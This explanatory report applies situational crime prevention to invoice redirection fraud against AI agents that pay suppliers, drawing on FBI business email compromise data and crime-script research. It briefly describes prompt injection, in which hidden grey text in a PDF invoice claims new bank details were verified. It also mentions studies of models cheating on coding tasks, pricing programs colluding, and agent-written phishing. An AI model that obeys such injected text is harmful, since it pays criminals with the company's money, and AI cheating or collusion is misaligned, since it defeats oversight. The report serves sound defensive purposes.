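# Situational Crime Prevention Against Fraud That Exploits AI Agents

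## What situational crime prevention is, and how it applies to AI agents

Situational crime prevention aims to reduce a specific kind of crime by changing the immediate circumstances that make it easy, safe or rewarding, rather than by reforming or punishing offenders. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, the criminologist Ronald Clarke (1997) reports that post offices, convenience stores and banks substantially reduced robbery by making their premises harder to rob. Clarke traces the idea to British Home Office research of the 1960s and 1970s on the treatment of young offenders. Whether a boy ran away from a hostel or training school, or reoffended while living there, seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background.

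Companies have begun to give some of their office work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses a looser definition from 1995, which covers any software with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. A business procedure is an AI-run process when an agent makes some of the decisions in it without a person approving each one. The most important case for fraud is paying suppliers, where the agent reads a supplier's messages, updates the bank details on file, checks the invoice against the order and sends the money.

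Criminals already exploited this process when people ran it. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal impersonates a business contact, or takes over the contact's real email account, to obtain a payment. Often the company really owes the payment, but the criminal writes as the supplier to announce a change of bank, and the company pays the next invoice into the wrong account. The offence is authorised push payment (APP) fraud if the criminal deceives the account holder into sending the money, rather than breaking into the account to send it. The receiving account often belongs to a money mule, a person whose bank account criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The Australian Institute of Criminology's review *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* compared step-by-step accounts of several internet frauds and found three elements in common: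 communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers and using mules.

AI agents give criminals another way to commit fraud through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a PDF invoice might say in tiny grey type that the finance department has already verified the new account. A clerk who noticed this would probably call to check, but an agent might accept the claim and pay. There is still little public evidence of fraud groups exploiting payment agents, so anyone planning defences has to reason largely from business email compromise, other payment fraud and controlled tests of agents.

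### Choice and opportunity

Clarke criticizes his fellow criminologists for confusing why some people become criminals with why crimes occur. Explaining why someone becomes a criminal isn't enough to explain a crime, because a crime requires both a willing offender and an opportunity. Two theories explain the role of opportunity.

Derek Cornish and Clarke set out the rational choice view in 1986. As the College of Policing (2022) summarises it, potential offenders choose whether to commit a crime and which method to use, and they look for the most reward at the least risk. Clarke assumes only "some rationality" and a good deal of adaptability. He counts moral discomfort among the drawbacks that offenders weigh, since plenty of people who would take small things from an employer would never rob a stranger. The view fits fraud better than it fits a bar fight. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019),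 in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, think it may fit online crime even better than physical crime, because so many online offences take skill and planning. They allow for exceptions, such as the user who stumbles on a bug in a website and tries it out to see what happens. A payment agent could similarly tempt a supplier who had no plan to commit fraud but discovers by accident that the agent pays duplicate invoices.

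The other is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979 to explain changes in American crime rates between 1947 and 1974. They argued that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. A neighbour or a colleague can be a guardian, as well as a police officer. Cohen and Felson judged the suitability of a target by its value, its inertia (how hard it is to carry off), its visibility and its accessibility. Money in a company's account is a suitable target by these criteria because it has almost no inertia, and the inbox that leads to it has to stay accessible so that suppliers can write to it.

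In a payment process, the target is the money, and one of its guardians used to be the clerk who noticed that a supplier's email looked odd and phoned to check. When an agent replaces the clerk, the guardian changes, but the offender still wants the money and it is no easier to move. The agent works faster than the clerk and without getting bored, but someone can persuade it in ways that would not fool a clerk.

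Clarke argues that preventive measures must fit "highly specific forms of crime", and illustrates this with Poyner and Webb's study of burglary in a British city. Thieves after cash and jewellery worked on foot in older homes near the centre, while thieves after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better sightlines over parking places were the remedy for the suburbs, but would have done little for the inner city. Payment fraud also needs different measures for different forms. A check on changes to bank details can stop a criminal from redirecting a real supplier's payment, because he has to change the details already on file. It does nothing about an invoice from an invented company, because there are no earlier details to change.

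### Five ways to reduce opportunity

The first edition of Clarke's book listed twelve techniques, and the 1997 edition listed sixteen. In 2003 Cornish and Clarke published the chart of 25 techniques that most researchers now use and that Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reprints. The techniques fall into five groups of five, one for each way of making an offence less attractive.

A company can raise the effort a crime takes. If it confirms every change of bank details by phoning a number it already holds, a criminal needs not only a forged email but also control of the supplier's phone or help from whoever answers it. The company can raise the risk by sending notice of each change to the supplier's previous contact address and holding the first payment for two days, so that the real supplier has time to object while the evidence is recent. It can also reduce the reward by setting an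 unattended payment limit, the amount below which an AI agent may pay without a person's approval. This caps what a criminal can gain from a single successful lie. *Effectiveness of fraud interventions* examines daily payment limits, which apply the same idea to the whole account, as a remedy for bank impersonation fraud.

Reducing provocation is a less obvious fit. This category covers frustration, disputes, peer pressure and imitation. In payments, an example is a supplier who has waited four months for his money and pads the next invoice to compensate. Paying on time removes that grievance. Removing excuses applies to much the same people. If the supplier agreement clearly requires duplicate payments to be returned within a week, a supplier who keeps one cannot claim to have misunderstood.

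These last two measures are worth having because Clarke's definition covers "a wide range of offenders", including employees and real suppliers. They will not deter an organised fraud group, which has no grievance against the company and needs no excuse. Ife and colleagues also caution that nobody understands very clearly how such provocations and prompts affect decisions in online crime.

The boundaries between the techniques are also loose. In the handbook chapter *Computer science*, Hartel and Junger (2019) compared seven earlier reviews that matched computer security tools to the 25 techniques. The reviewers had variously classified intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for malicious traffic, as target hardening, access control, exit screening, place management and formal surveillance. Some classified encryption as a way to harden a target, and others as a way to deny the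 thief any benefit. Hartel and Junger resolve this by specifying the crime. In laptop theft, disk encryption does both, because it makes the data harder to read and makes the laptop worth less to a thief who can't read it. The 25 techniques are best treated as a checklist that keeps a planner from stopping at the first few ideas. They don't predict which measure will work.

### Crimes with, against and by AI

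Criminologists have mostly looked at AI from other angles. Campedelli uses Hayward and Maas's 2021 classification, which sorts AI crime by the role the AI plays. In crimes *with* AI, the criminal uses it as a tool, as in AI-driven social engineering. In crimes *against* AI, the criminal exploits a weakness in an AI system, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. In crimes *by* AI, the system itself commits the unlawful act. Campedelli's examples include experiments in which trading and pricing programs manipulated markets or colluded, and a real case in which an AI agent bought illegal goods online.

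Fraud on a payment agent is a crime against AI, although the offender uses the AI to reach the money and the company bears the loss. Crimes with AI are relevant to this fraud when they help offenders reach agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* names three capabilities of concern: realistic fake audio, images and video; planning combined with web search; and agents that could sustain large-scale criminal activity without human oversight. All three could help an offender send each of a thousand companies a plausible message that appears to come from a supplier it really uses.

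Very little published work applies situational crime prevention directly to AI agents. The closest is probably Johnson (2024), *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, which discusses online fraud, crimes involving AI and crime in the metaverse. Johnson criticises universities, police and governments for waiting until new kinds of offence appear before studying them. He cites survey estimates that online fraud and related offences are as common as traditional crimes in England and Wales, and he proposes using futures thinking to spot opportunities for crime earlier.

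Campedelli writes more directly about agents but asks a different question. He wants criminologists to study AI agents as social actors and not only as tools, especially when agents interact without a person between them. He worries that these interactions may produce fraud or manipulation that nobody planned, and he doubts that theories of human crime can explain it. That doubt has less force when the agent works for the victim, because the offender is still a person or group seeking money, and rational choice theory can help explain their behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested several criminological theories on models' own cheating in coding tasks. The effect of telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

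### A theory of streets and shops

Routine activity theory was developed for offences in which the thief and the property have to be in the same place at the same time, and much of the practical advice that came with it concerns places, such as lighting car parks, closing streets and watching trouble spots. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, gave the fullest early statement of the objection that this approach does not transfer easily to the internet. He argued that virtual spaces come and go and that no distance separates them, so it means little to say that an offender is near a target. He also argued that online activity lacks the regular daily timing of work and travel. He described features that other writers had credited to the internet, such as ease of disguise and the power of one person with few resources to reach thousands of others at once. Yar concluded that the theory's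 core concepts carry over to a significant degree, but that the differences rule out applying it wholesale.

The fullest reply comes from Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and Cybercrime*. They concede that some of the field's tools, such as working out where a serial offender lives from the locations of his crimes, are inherently geographical, and they don't expect all of these to work online. But they argue that the theory only requires offender and target to meet, and that they need not meet in a physical place. A phishing email can sit in an inbox for days, and the two meet when the victim opens it, even if the sender is offline by then. They call the setting of such a meeting a "cyber place" and describe it by how people interact there, how much others can see, and what people mainly use it for.

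Their evidence is that online crime clusters. If it were random, there would be no particular circumstances worth changing. In the studies they collect, people who bank, shop and download online report more identity theft, and people who sell things online are the most likely to be defrauded when they buy. Ife and colleagues add that attackers recompromise outdated WordPress sites about twice as often as sites running current versions.

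Surveys that test routine activity theory on victims have given less consistent results. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, said that neither theoretical analysis nor earlier empirical studies had settled whether the theory works online, so they tested value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship again on a sample of 9,161 people. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* still describes the findings as inconsistent, and attributes this partly to the variety of offences called cybercrime. Clarke would probably expect this, because situational prevention depends on details that are lost when a study groups hacking with harassment.

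The part of Yar's objection about place is fairly easy to answer for payment agents. A supplier inbox has an address and an owner. The owner decides who may write to it, what the agent may do with a message and which actions need a person's approval, so the inbox is easier to redesign than most streets.

His points about scale and disguise are harder to dismiss. Hartel and Junger note that sending millions of phishing emails is almost as easy as sending one, and that phishing can be profitable even if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. Making each message slightly less likely to work may therefore barely reduce the profits. Forcing the criminal to do new work for every company should reduce them more, at least until AI does that work.

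Caller-ID, which shows the recipient who is calling, has been hard to transfer to the internet because offenders there can disguise themselves. When telephone companies in New Jersey introduced it, obscene calls seem to have fallen substantially, and Clarke presents this as proof that changing the circumstances can reduce even an offence that looks random. Hartel and Junger looked for an internet equivalent and found two designs that attach a sender's identity to network traffic. Both fail against an offender who works from a hijacked computer, because they trace the traffic only as far as that computer. BEC has the same problem whenever the criminal has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, because the sender's address is correct and an agent that checks it will find nothing wrong.

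### What the evaluations show

Brewer, de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues (2019), in a chapter also called *Situational Crime Prevention*, found that situational measures are by far the most common way of trying to prevent cybercrime, but that it is still unclear whether they work. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2023), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and found that most of the research applying the approach to cybercrime used only a few of the 25 techniques and rarely explained how a technique was supposed to reduce the opportunity for crime.

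The strictest test is *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch research institute NSCR that counted only studies that measured crime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. Only one technique, the warning banner, had studies that met this standard. In most of these experiments, researchers set up decoy computers and randomly showed hackers who broke in a threatening message, a neutral one or sometimes nothing. The banners appeared to shorten the time intruders spent inside, but had mixed effects on the number of break-ins, repeat visits and commands typed. Results elsewhere were more encouraging. A deterrent message halved visits to a site offering barely legal pornography, and banners aimed at young people coincided with a levelling-off in attacks that knock websites offline, which had been rising.

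These experiments are respectable, but their conditions were very different from those in accounts payable. Most of them tested intruders who had already entered a system and were looking at its screen. A criminal who emails an invoice to an agent sees only the reply, if there is one.

Reviews of fraud prevention are more directly relevant, but their evidence is weaker. Prenzler (2020), in *What works in fraud prevention*, searched for real projects that had tried to reduce fraud and found two that met the best scientific standards, plus 17 with some evidence of a likely benefit. Most of the 17 compared a group with itself before and after the change, often over a year or less, so a fall in fraud could easily have happened anyway. Even so, Prenzler thought the 19 projects supported the situational approach, especially measures that set rules, reduced anonymity, extended guardianship and formal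 surveillance, or made it easier to comply. All of these measures have obvious counterparts in a payment process.

Gotelaere and Paoli (2025), in *Prevention and Control of Financial Fraud*, reviewed a broader set of studies and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Most of the 159 studies collected data at only one point in time, and many had weak methods. All gave only limited information on whether the measures worked or what they cost. A finance director choosing between requiring a phone call for every change of bank details and lowering the limit on unattended payments will find little in these studies on how much either would save.

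## Defining the problem from data on business email compromise

A company that wants to protect an AI-run payment process has to start with one specific type of offence, but official statistics rarely use categories that narrow. The nearest category in American data is business email compromise. The main public figures on it come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit that collects complaints from victims of internet crime and publishes annual totals.

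The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 BEC complaints and $3.047 billion in losses. BEC accounted for one complaint in forty, but only investment fraud caused larger losses that year. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* provides earlier figures, back to 2022. The last two columns below are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average per complaint | Share of all losses reported to IC3 |
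|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.742 billion | $126,000 | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 | 15% |

BEC is a large but slow-growing crime. Losses were 11% higher in 2025 than in 2022, while losses from all internet crime doubled, with investment fraud responsible for about half of that increase. BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025 after three flat years, but complaints of all kinds rose by 17%, so the rise in BEC complaints may only mean that more victims are reporting.

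The average loss of $123,000 is about six times the average for all complaints, but it is a poor guide to the typical case. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* describes one BEC complaint for $50 million, involving a construction project in the New York area. If IC3 counted it in full, it raised that year's average by more than $2,000. The median loss is probably well below the average, but the FBI doesn't publish it.

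In the New York case, banks froze about $46 million of the money at the FBI's request. The FBI calls its totals "adjusted losses" but doesn't explain whether it subtracts money recovered in this way. The totals also leave out losses that victims don't report. When the FBI got inside the systems of the ransomware group Hive, it found that only about a fifth of the victims had reported the crime. The proportion may be higher for BEC, because a company that has just paid the wrong account may get the money back if it reports quickly.

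### What the FBI counts as BEC

A prevention plan can't treat these 24,768 complaints as one problem. The FBI lists several schemes that have historically come under BEC: compromised supplier email accounts, requests for W-2 forms (which show American employees' pay and tax), attacks on property sales, and fraudulent requests for large numbers of gift cards. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, a public warning with figures up to 2022, some cases involve no payment request. Victims include individuals as well as companies.

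Two cases from 2025 show how little the category depends on the circumstances of the offence. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to complete a property purchase when she or he received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The money went to an account belonging to the victim of a different scam, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account over the Missouri case, so it queried the new transfer, which the sending bank then recalled.

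An investigator would group these two cases because the same mule account links them, but the opportunities for fraud were quite different. A city government pays other organisations every week and can change its procedures, while a home buyer may make one transfer of that size in a lifetime and has no payment department to redesign. Most measures that would protect the city would be useless to the home buyer.

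### How the money leaves

An agent that pays suppliers will normally use bank transfers, so it matters whether BEC criminals receive money that way. In the FBI report's chart of BEC payment types, one type accounts for 86% and the next for only 7%. *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, interprets the 86% as cryptocurrency and the 7% as bank transfers, and calls this a "fundamental evolution" in the threat.

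The law firm almost certainly swapped the two. Elsewhere in the same report, the FBI counts 1,526 BEC complaints that mention cryptocurrency at all. They made up about 6% of BEC complaints and accounted for $84 million, or less than 3% of BEC losses. Those figures are consistent with the 7% slice but not with the 86% one. The chart's other categories include payment cards, gift cards and cash, which could hardly account for most of a fraud with an average loss of $123,000. That leaves wire transfers and payments through ACH, the American interbank transfer network, as the 86% slice.

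The money may still end up as cryptocurrency. In 2023 the FBI noticed criminals increasingly directing BEC payments to accounts that banks hold for cryptocurrency exchanges. But the victim makes an ordinary transfer to a bank account. A criminal can therefore steal through a payment agent that has no unusual powers, by getting it to make a routine payment to the wrong account number.

### Why start with invoice redirection fraud

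In invoice redirection fraud, a criminal diverts a genuine supplier payment to their own account. UK statistics count it separately as invoice and mandate scam, while the FBI includes it in BEC and publishes no separate total. Some evidence suggests that the method behind it, supplier impersonation, is common. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Security* cites a 2025 report that puts supplier impersonation at 60% among BEC tactics, compared with 63% for impersonation of other third parties and 49% for impersonation of senior executives. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so the tactics overlap and the figures can't be used to divide up the $3 billion.

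The offence's fit with the process is therefore a stronger reason to start here than the size of the losses. Other types of business email compromise fit less well. Gift card fraud needs someone who can buy gift cards, which a supplier payment agent has no reason to do. W-2 fraud targets payroll records. A fake message from the chief executive demanding an urgent transfer usually comes without an order or a delivery, so an agent that pays only against matching documents should reject it.

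In invoice redirection, the supplier is real, the company ordered the goods, the goods arrived and the amount is correct. Only the bank account is wrong, so the invoice still matches the order. Comparing invoices with orders is the sort of work a company would buy an agent to do, and the agent could compare every invoice correctly and still pay the criminal.

The offence also has a step that is easy to identify. Whether the criminal forges the supplier's address or writes from the supplier's real mailbox, the company has to accept new bank details. Each change leaves a dated entry in a database, so analysts can count the changes and managers can set rules for them.

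A company also usually discovers a successful redirection, because the real supplier will eventually ask for its money. It may never discover that a small invoice was for consulting work nobody did, so it could not easily tell whether its defences against that fraud were working.

Choosing the offence that people already understand best carries a risk. Everything known about BEC comes from criminals deceiving people, and criminals who target agents may prefer a different fraud. For example, an agent that would question a change of bank details might still pay the same invoice twice. Invoice redirection is a sensible first case, but a company shouldn't assume that it will be the most common fraud against agents.

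The analyst should define the offence as one in which a criminal posing as an existing supplier gets a company to replace the supplier's bank details, and the company then pays a genuine debt into an account the criminal controls or uses. This definition covers both forged and hijacked email accounts, but excludes invented suppliers, fake orders from executives, and thefts in which the criminal breaks into the company's bank account and makes the transfer himself. A case counts as fraud on an AI-run process if an agent accepted the new details or released the payment without a person's approval. If the agent only summarised the request and a clerk approved it, the analyst should record the case separately, because the remedy may be to change what the clerk sees on the screen.

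### What the FBI's AI category measures

In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints as related to AI. It counted 22,364 across all types of crime, with losses of $893 million. Of these, 135 were BEC complaints, with losses of about $30 million, or roughly 1% of all BEC losses.

The AI-related label is very loose, covering any complaint in which the information the victim supplied mentions artificial intelligence. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and some of those victims may have put money into a fake AI company or trading program without the criminal using any AI. In other cases, the criminal may have used AI to write every email without the victim realising, because a well-written message that appears to come from a supplier gives no clue to how it was produced.

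The FBI recognises the second problem. It notes that investors reported $632 million in AI-related losses out of more than $8 billion in total, and says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't show it, because the figures would look the same if most of the other frauds had involved no AI.

The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The FBI says each complaint has only one crime type, yet the AI-related complaints it lists by crime type add up to about 13,500, nearly 9,000 short of the total. The losses fall about $95 million short. Even if all the missing losses were from BEC, the AI-related share of BEC losses would be only about 4%. The gap in the table therefore doesn't fully explain the low share, which could still result from victims failing to notice that AI was used.

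The AI-related BEC cases had an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC as a whole. Criminals may save cloned voices and other elaborate methods for larger targets. Victims may also investigate large losses more thoroughly, which would make them more likely to discover that AI played a part. With only 135 AI-related complaints, a few very large losses could account for the whole difference.

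British figures need the same caution. The City of London Police found that reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose by 395% from a small base, from 193 in 2024-25 to 956 in 2025-26. The associated losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Criminals may well have used AI more often, but the public also heard much more about it, and a victim who has read about voice cloning is more likely to suspect it. Because the count depends on what victims noticed, it can't be used to separate growth in AI use from growth in awareness.

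### Counting frauds on agents

Neither set of figures measures the offence defined above. The FBI describes BEC criminals using AI to imitate executives, with chat programs to write official-sounding emails and cloned voices to request payments. These are crimes *with* AI, in which the criminal still deceives a person. The FBI's 2025 report contains no cases in which a criminal tricked a company's AI agent into paying or changing payment details.

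That zero is weak evidence that such frauds don't happen. The report describes only a few BEC cases individually, and its statistics have no separate category for deceived agents. If a company complained that its agent had obeyed a false invoice, the complaint would get the same AI label as one about a cloned voice. If the company reported only that it had paid a fraudulent account, the complaint would look like any other BEC case. To identify frauds that deceived an agent, IC3 would have to ask who or what accepted the new bank details and whether a person approved the payment.

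The problem wouldn't be visible in the yearly totals either. Suppose agents took over 3% of the payments that BEC criminals target, and lost money at twice the rate of the people they replaced. BEC losses would rise by about $90 million a year. Between 2022 and 2025 the total changed by at least $177 million every year, so an increase of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

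The FBI doesn't record how many companies let agents pay suppliers. If hardly any do, there would be no cases to find even if agents were very easy to fool. The absence of cases would be more reassuring if thousands of companies had let agents make these payments for a year or more.

Surveys of companies could supply that number, but only if their questions cover whether an AI agent can change a supplier's bank details, and whether it can release a payment, without a person's approval. A finance department that says it uses AI for invoices may only have software that reads the amount from a PDF, while a clerk does everything else. It also matters who paid for the survey, because a company that sells payment agents benefits from the impression that they are already widely used.

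A company can answer these questions for itself much more easily than the FBI can answer them for the country. Its records should show how many suppliers changed their bank details last year, how many of those changes an agent accepted on its own, and how much money the company then paid into those accounts. Suppose the agent accepted 350 of 400 changes on its own, and the company paid $20 million into those 350 accounts. Even if none of the changes was fraudulent, the company now knows that $20 million depended on the agent's judgement.

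## Writing the crime script of a supplier payment fraud

After defining the offence, the analyst works out how a criminal would carry it out. A crime script is a step-by-step account of this, from preparation to disposal of the proceeds. Each step is a scene, with its own actors, tools, place and required conditions. An intervention point is a scene at which a measure can stop the offence or make it much harder. In invoice redirection, the supplier's account number may change in the company's records weeks before any money moves. An analyst who looks only at the payment will miss an earlier chance to stop the fraud.

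### From restaurants to car theft

The idea comes from research on how people and computers understand stories. In 1977 Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, proposed that people store their knowledge of familiar events as scripts. Their best-known example is the restaurant script: enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. If a story mentions only that a man ordered fish and left a large tip, readers use the script to infer that he ate it.

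In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish turned this into a method for analysing crime. He argued that people designing preventive measures usually had only fragments of information about how offenders worked, so they concentrated on a few moments, such as the choice of target. A general template would make them ask about every stage of the crime, and any scene they couldn't fill in would show them what they didn't know.

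Cornish's template, which he called the universal script, has nine scenes. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019) lists them in order as preparation, entry, pre-condition, instrumental pre-condition, instrumental initiation, instrumental actualisation, doing, post-condition and exit. Cornish's example of car theft makes the names clearer. The thief gets a screwdriver and a scaffold tube and picks his accomplices (preparation), then goes to a public car park (entry). He rejects cars with alarms and chooses an older Ford Cortina (instrumental pre-condition), forces the door lock (instrumental initiation), breaks the steering lock and starts the engine (instrumental actualisation), and drives away (doing). By the next day he has abandoned the car (post-condition). A teaching version from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing includes the exit from the car park and lists possible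 responses beside each stage, such as an attendant at the exit.

Dehghanniri argues in *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts* that no single template suits all offences, and gives the example of two researchers who scripted illegal waste dumping. They replaced Cornish's nine scenes with six activities, from the creation of the waste to its disposal. Payment fraud fits the nine scenes reasonably well, though some of the boundaries between them are a matter of taste.

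Everyone in a restaurant wants the meal to go smoothly, but Cornish points out that a crime has reluctant or unwitting participants and a hostile setting, so experienced offenders learn alternatives for the obstacles they expect. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, object that the concept borrowed from Abelson was unclear and is too narrow for what researchers now do with it. Their criticism of the theory is fair, but a finance department can ignore most of it. The department needs an accurate account of events, whether or not the offender has anything like a script in his head.

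### Tracks and entries

A track is one way through a script. The restaurant script, for example, has a fast-food track, in which the customer pays before eating. Cornish recommends starting with a specific instance of a crime and grouping it with similar ones later, because generalising early can hide differences that matter for prevention.

He uses car "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, to show how quickly tracks multiply. Ringing has five main scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With only two ways to do each, there are 32 possible tracks. Most won't work well, and offenders settle on a few that do. The others are still worth listing because offenders might turn to them if a measure blocks their usual track.

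The same exercise works for invoice redirection. The criminal can write from an address that resembles the supplier's or from the supplier's real mailbox. He can ask for the change in an email or print a new account number on an invoice. He can receive the money in a recruited mule's account or in one opened under a name like the supplier's. These three choices combine into eight routes. A perfect check on the sender's address would close the four that use a lookalike address but not the four that use the supplier's real mailbox.

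The analyst should make five entries for each scene: the actor, the action, the tool, the required condition and the trace it leaves. Cornish covers most of these with the theatrical terms cast, props and locations. The trace comes from forensic work. Rossy and Ribaux (2020), in *Orienting the Development of Crime Analysis Processes in Police Organisations*, use physical and digital traces to reconstruct how offenders worked and to link incidents that seem separate. Lwin Tun and Birks (2023), in *Supporting crime script analyses of scams with natural language processing*, recommend writing actions in a consistent form, such as subject, verb and object. This helps because an entry such as "bank details changed" doesn't show whether a clerk, an AI agent or the criminal changed them.

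In the scene where the criminal asks for the change, the actor is a criminal posing as a supplier, the action is asking the company to pay a new account, and the tool is the supplier's hijacked mailbox. The required condition is that the company accepts such requests by email. The traces are the message and the login records of the supplier's email provider. The condition is the most useful entry for prevention because the company controls it. The login records may be the best evidence of who did it, but the company can't see them.

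### Where the information comes from

Every source of information about a crime covers some scenes better than others. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*, a 2023 review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes talking to offenders as arguably the ideal method, since they perform most of the actions. But as Cornish notes, practised offenders do much of their work automatically, so they may leave out steps when describing it. He suggests asking them about specific crimes, including those they abandoned or bungled.

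Offenders also write advice for each other. Hutchings and Pastrana analysed 6,519 posts by 2,401 members of an underground forum about a fraud in which the offender sells sexual images, usually stolen, while posing as the person in them. The posts were detailed enough to fill all nine scenes. However, some members copied other people's tutorials, apparently to improve their reputation on the forum, and others complained about false information. One member warned readers to be careful about sharing a new method, because doing so could lose them hundreds. A script built from tutorials may therefore describe methods that no longer earn much.

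Police case files have a different bias. Cornish observes that police who investigate stolen cars pay more attention to how thieves disguise them than to information that might prevent the theft, because their job is detection. In fraud, the files are also incomplete. Rossy and Ribaux cite survey estimates that only 10 to 15% of online fraud is reported, and describe a Swiss region where officers generally failed to code such cases correctly when first recording them. Different groups may steal the passwords, deceive the victim and launder the money, so the police may record one fraud as several unrelated cases.

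Court records are more thorough, but they cover only offenders whom the police caught and prosecutors charged. Their content also depends on what the prosecution needs to prove. A prosecutor who can prove that a man knowingly passed on stolen money has little reason to establish how his associates chose the supplier. A detailed Dutch script of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, draws on both court documents and interviews with experts.

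Victims' reports are plentiful, but victims see little of the offender's preparation. Lwin Tun and Birks illustrate a script with an invented example in which the victim buys a phone that never arrives. The victim performs nine of the script's fourteen actions, and the offender's only preparation is posting a fake listing. The Irish police force, An Garda Síochána (2021), warns that victims of invoice redirection may not find out until the supplier sends a reminder, when the clerk has to recall an unremarkable email from weeks earlier.

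An agent's logs could be much better evidence than a clerk's memory. They can record the time of every message the agent read, every change it made and every payment it sent. They can also include failed attempts, which a clerk would probably delete. But they begin when the criminal's message arrives, so they do not show how he chose the supplier or got into its mailbox. The explanations the model produces may also be wrong. If an agent writes that it accepted new bank details because the letterhead matched, the real cause may have been something else in the document. If the company keeps the agent's summary of an invoice but not the original file, it may lose the hidden text that misled the agent.

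### What online frauds have in common

The Australian review looked for scripts, or at least descriptions of offenders' methods, across many kinds of internet fraud. It screened 1,970 records and kept 19 studies, on offences that included phishing, romance scams, investment fraud and ransomware. The scripts had victim contact, enablers and mules in common.

The criminal usually contacts the victim by phone or email, but sometimes the victim makes contact first, for example by writing to a fake pet shop. Enablers are people outside the core group who supply something it lacks. The review's examples include programmers, bank employees who pass on customers' details, and postal workers who intercept letters containing online banking logins. The reviewers doubt that criminals could commit these offences without any such help. Mules separate the core group from the money. If the victim paid the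 offenders directly, the bank or the police could identify them much more easily.

One of the studies, Loggen and Leukfeldt's Dutch script of phishing, shows how such a fraud splits into two tracks. The group forms, obtains its phishing software and contacts victims. On one track, it then gets hold of victims' bank cards and withdraws money with them. On the other, it obtains verification codes, often by phoning the victim and posing as a bank employee, and transfers the money to mules or to companies that sell goods. The tracks rejoin when the group sells any goods it has bought and spends the proceeds.

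The three elements are a good guide to what a payment fraud needs, but the review can't show how common each one is. Many studies described only a few stages, and it excluded work that didn't discuss a financial transaction or strategies for committing the fraud. Very few of the studies proposed prevention measures.

An AI agent in the victim's accounts department directly changes only the first of these elements. The criminal still has to communicate, but now with software. AI on the criminal's side may reduce his need for some enablers, such as translators and programmers, but it can't intercept a letter. With either kind of AI, he still needs an account to receive the money.

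The closest existing script is *Crime script for mandate fraud* (Donegan, 2019). Mandate fraud is a British name for invoice redirection and related offences. Donegan reviewed the literature to help police standardise their investigations. Companies could not yet buy agents of this kind when the paper appeared, so the agent's part in the script has to come from other sources.

### Cheap research and small victims

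Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a script of business email compromise in 2026. The seven-step script describes the version in which someone with authority over money receives an urgent request that appears to come from a superior. The first four steps are slow preparation, such as identifying a victim and a person to impersonate. The fifth is writing a convincing message, the sixth is delivering it, and the seventh takes place with the victim.

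Talos thinks AI can automate the first four steps and personalise the message in the fifth. This would make it worthwhile to attack small organisations, which used to be uneconomic targets because of the research needed. Talos gives the example of a community sports club whose treasurer received a fake request for a fairly small sum and became suspicious because the tone was slightly wrong.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a criminal spends £150 worth of time on each target and one attempt in fifty succeeds. Each success costs him £7,500, so he would lose money by stealing a £900 payment. If software reduces the cost of an attempt to £1, each success costs £50 and the same payment earns him £850. The saving is smaller in practice because he still has to pay for mules, and AI does little to reduce that cost. Even so, payments small enough for a company to let its agent make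 them alone could become worth stealing.

There is some evidence that the automation works. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey of research on agents and security, reports that agents can collect information on targets, build profiles, write and send the emails, and learn from the results. It also cites an experiment in which people clicked on 46.67% of agent-generated phishing emails. But getting a link clicked is much easier than getting a supplier's bank account changed, so this figure can't be used as the success rate of payment fraud.

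Talos proposes measures for every step. To disrupt the first four, it suggests creating fictitious organisations that an attacker's AI would find online. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to them, so email providers could block whoever does. At the fifth step, AI companies could look for repeated patterns of research and message-writing. Talos considers the sixth step the most effective place to act, because email providers can limit or block accounts that behave abnormally or send a lot of mail. At the seventh, it recommends greater awareness, verified purchase orders and a delay before payment.

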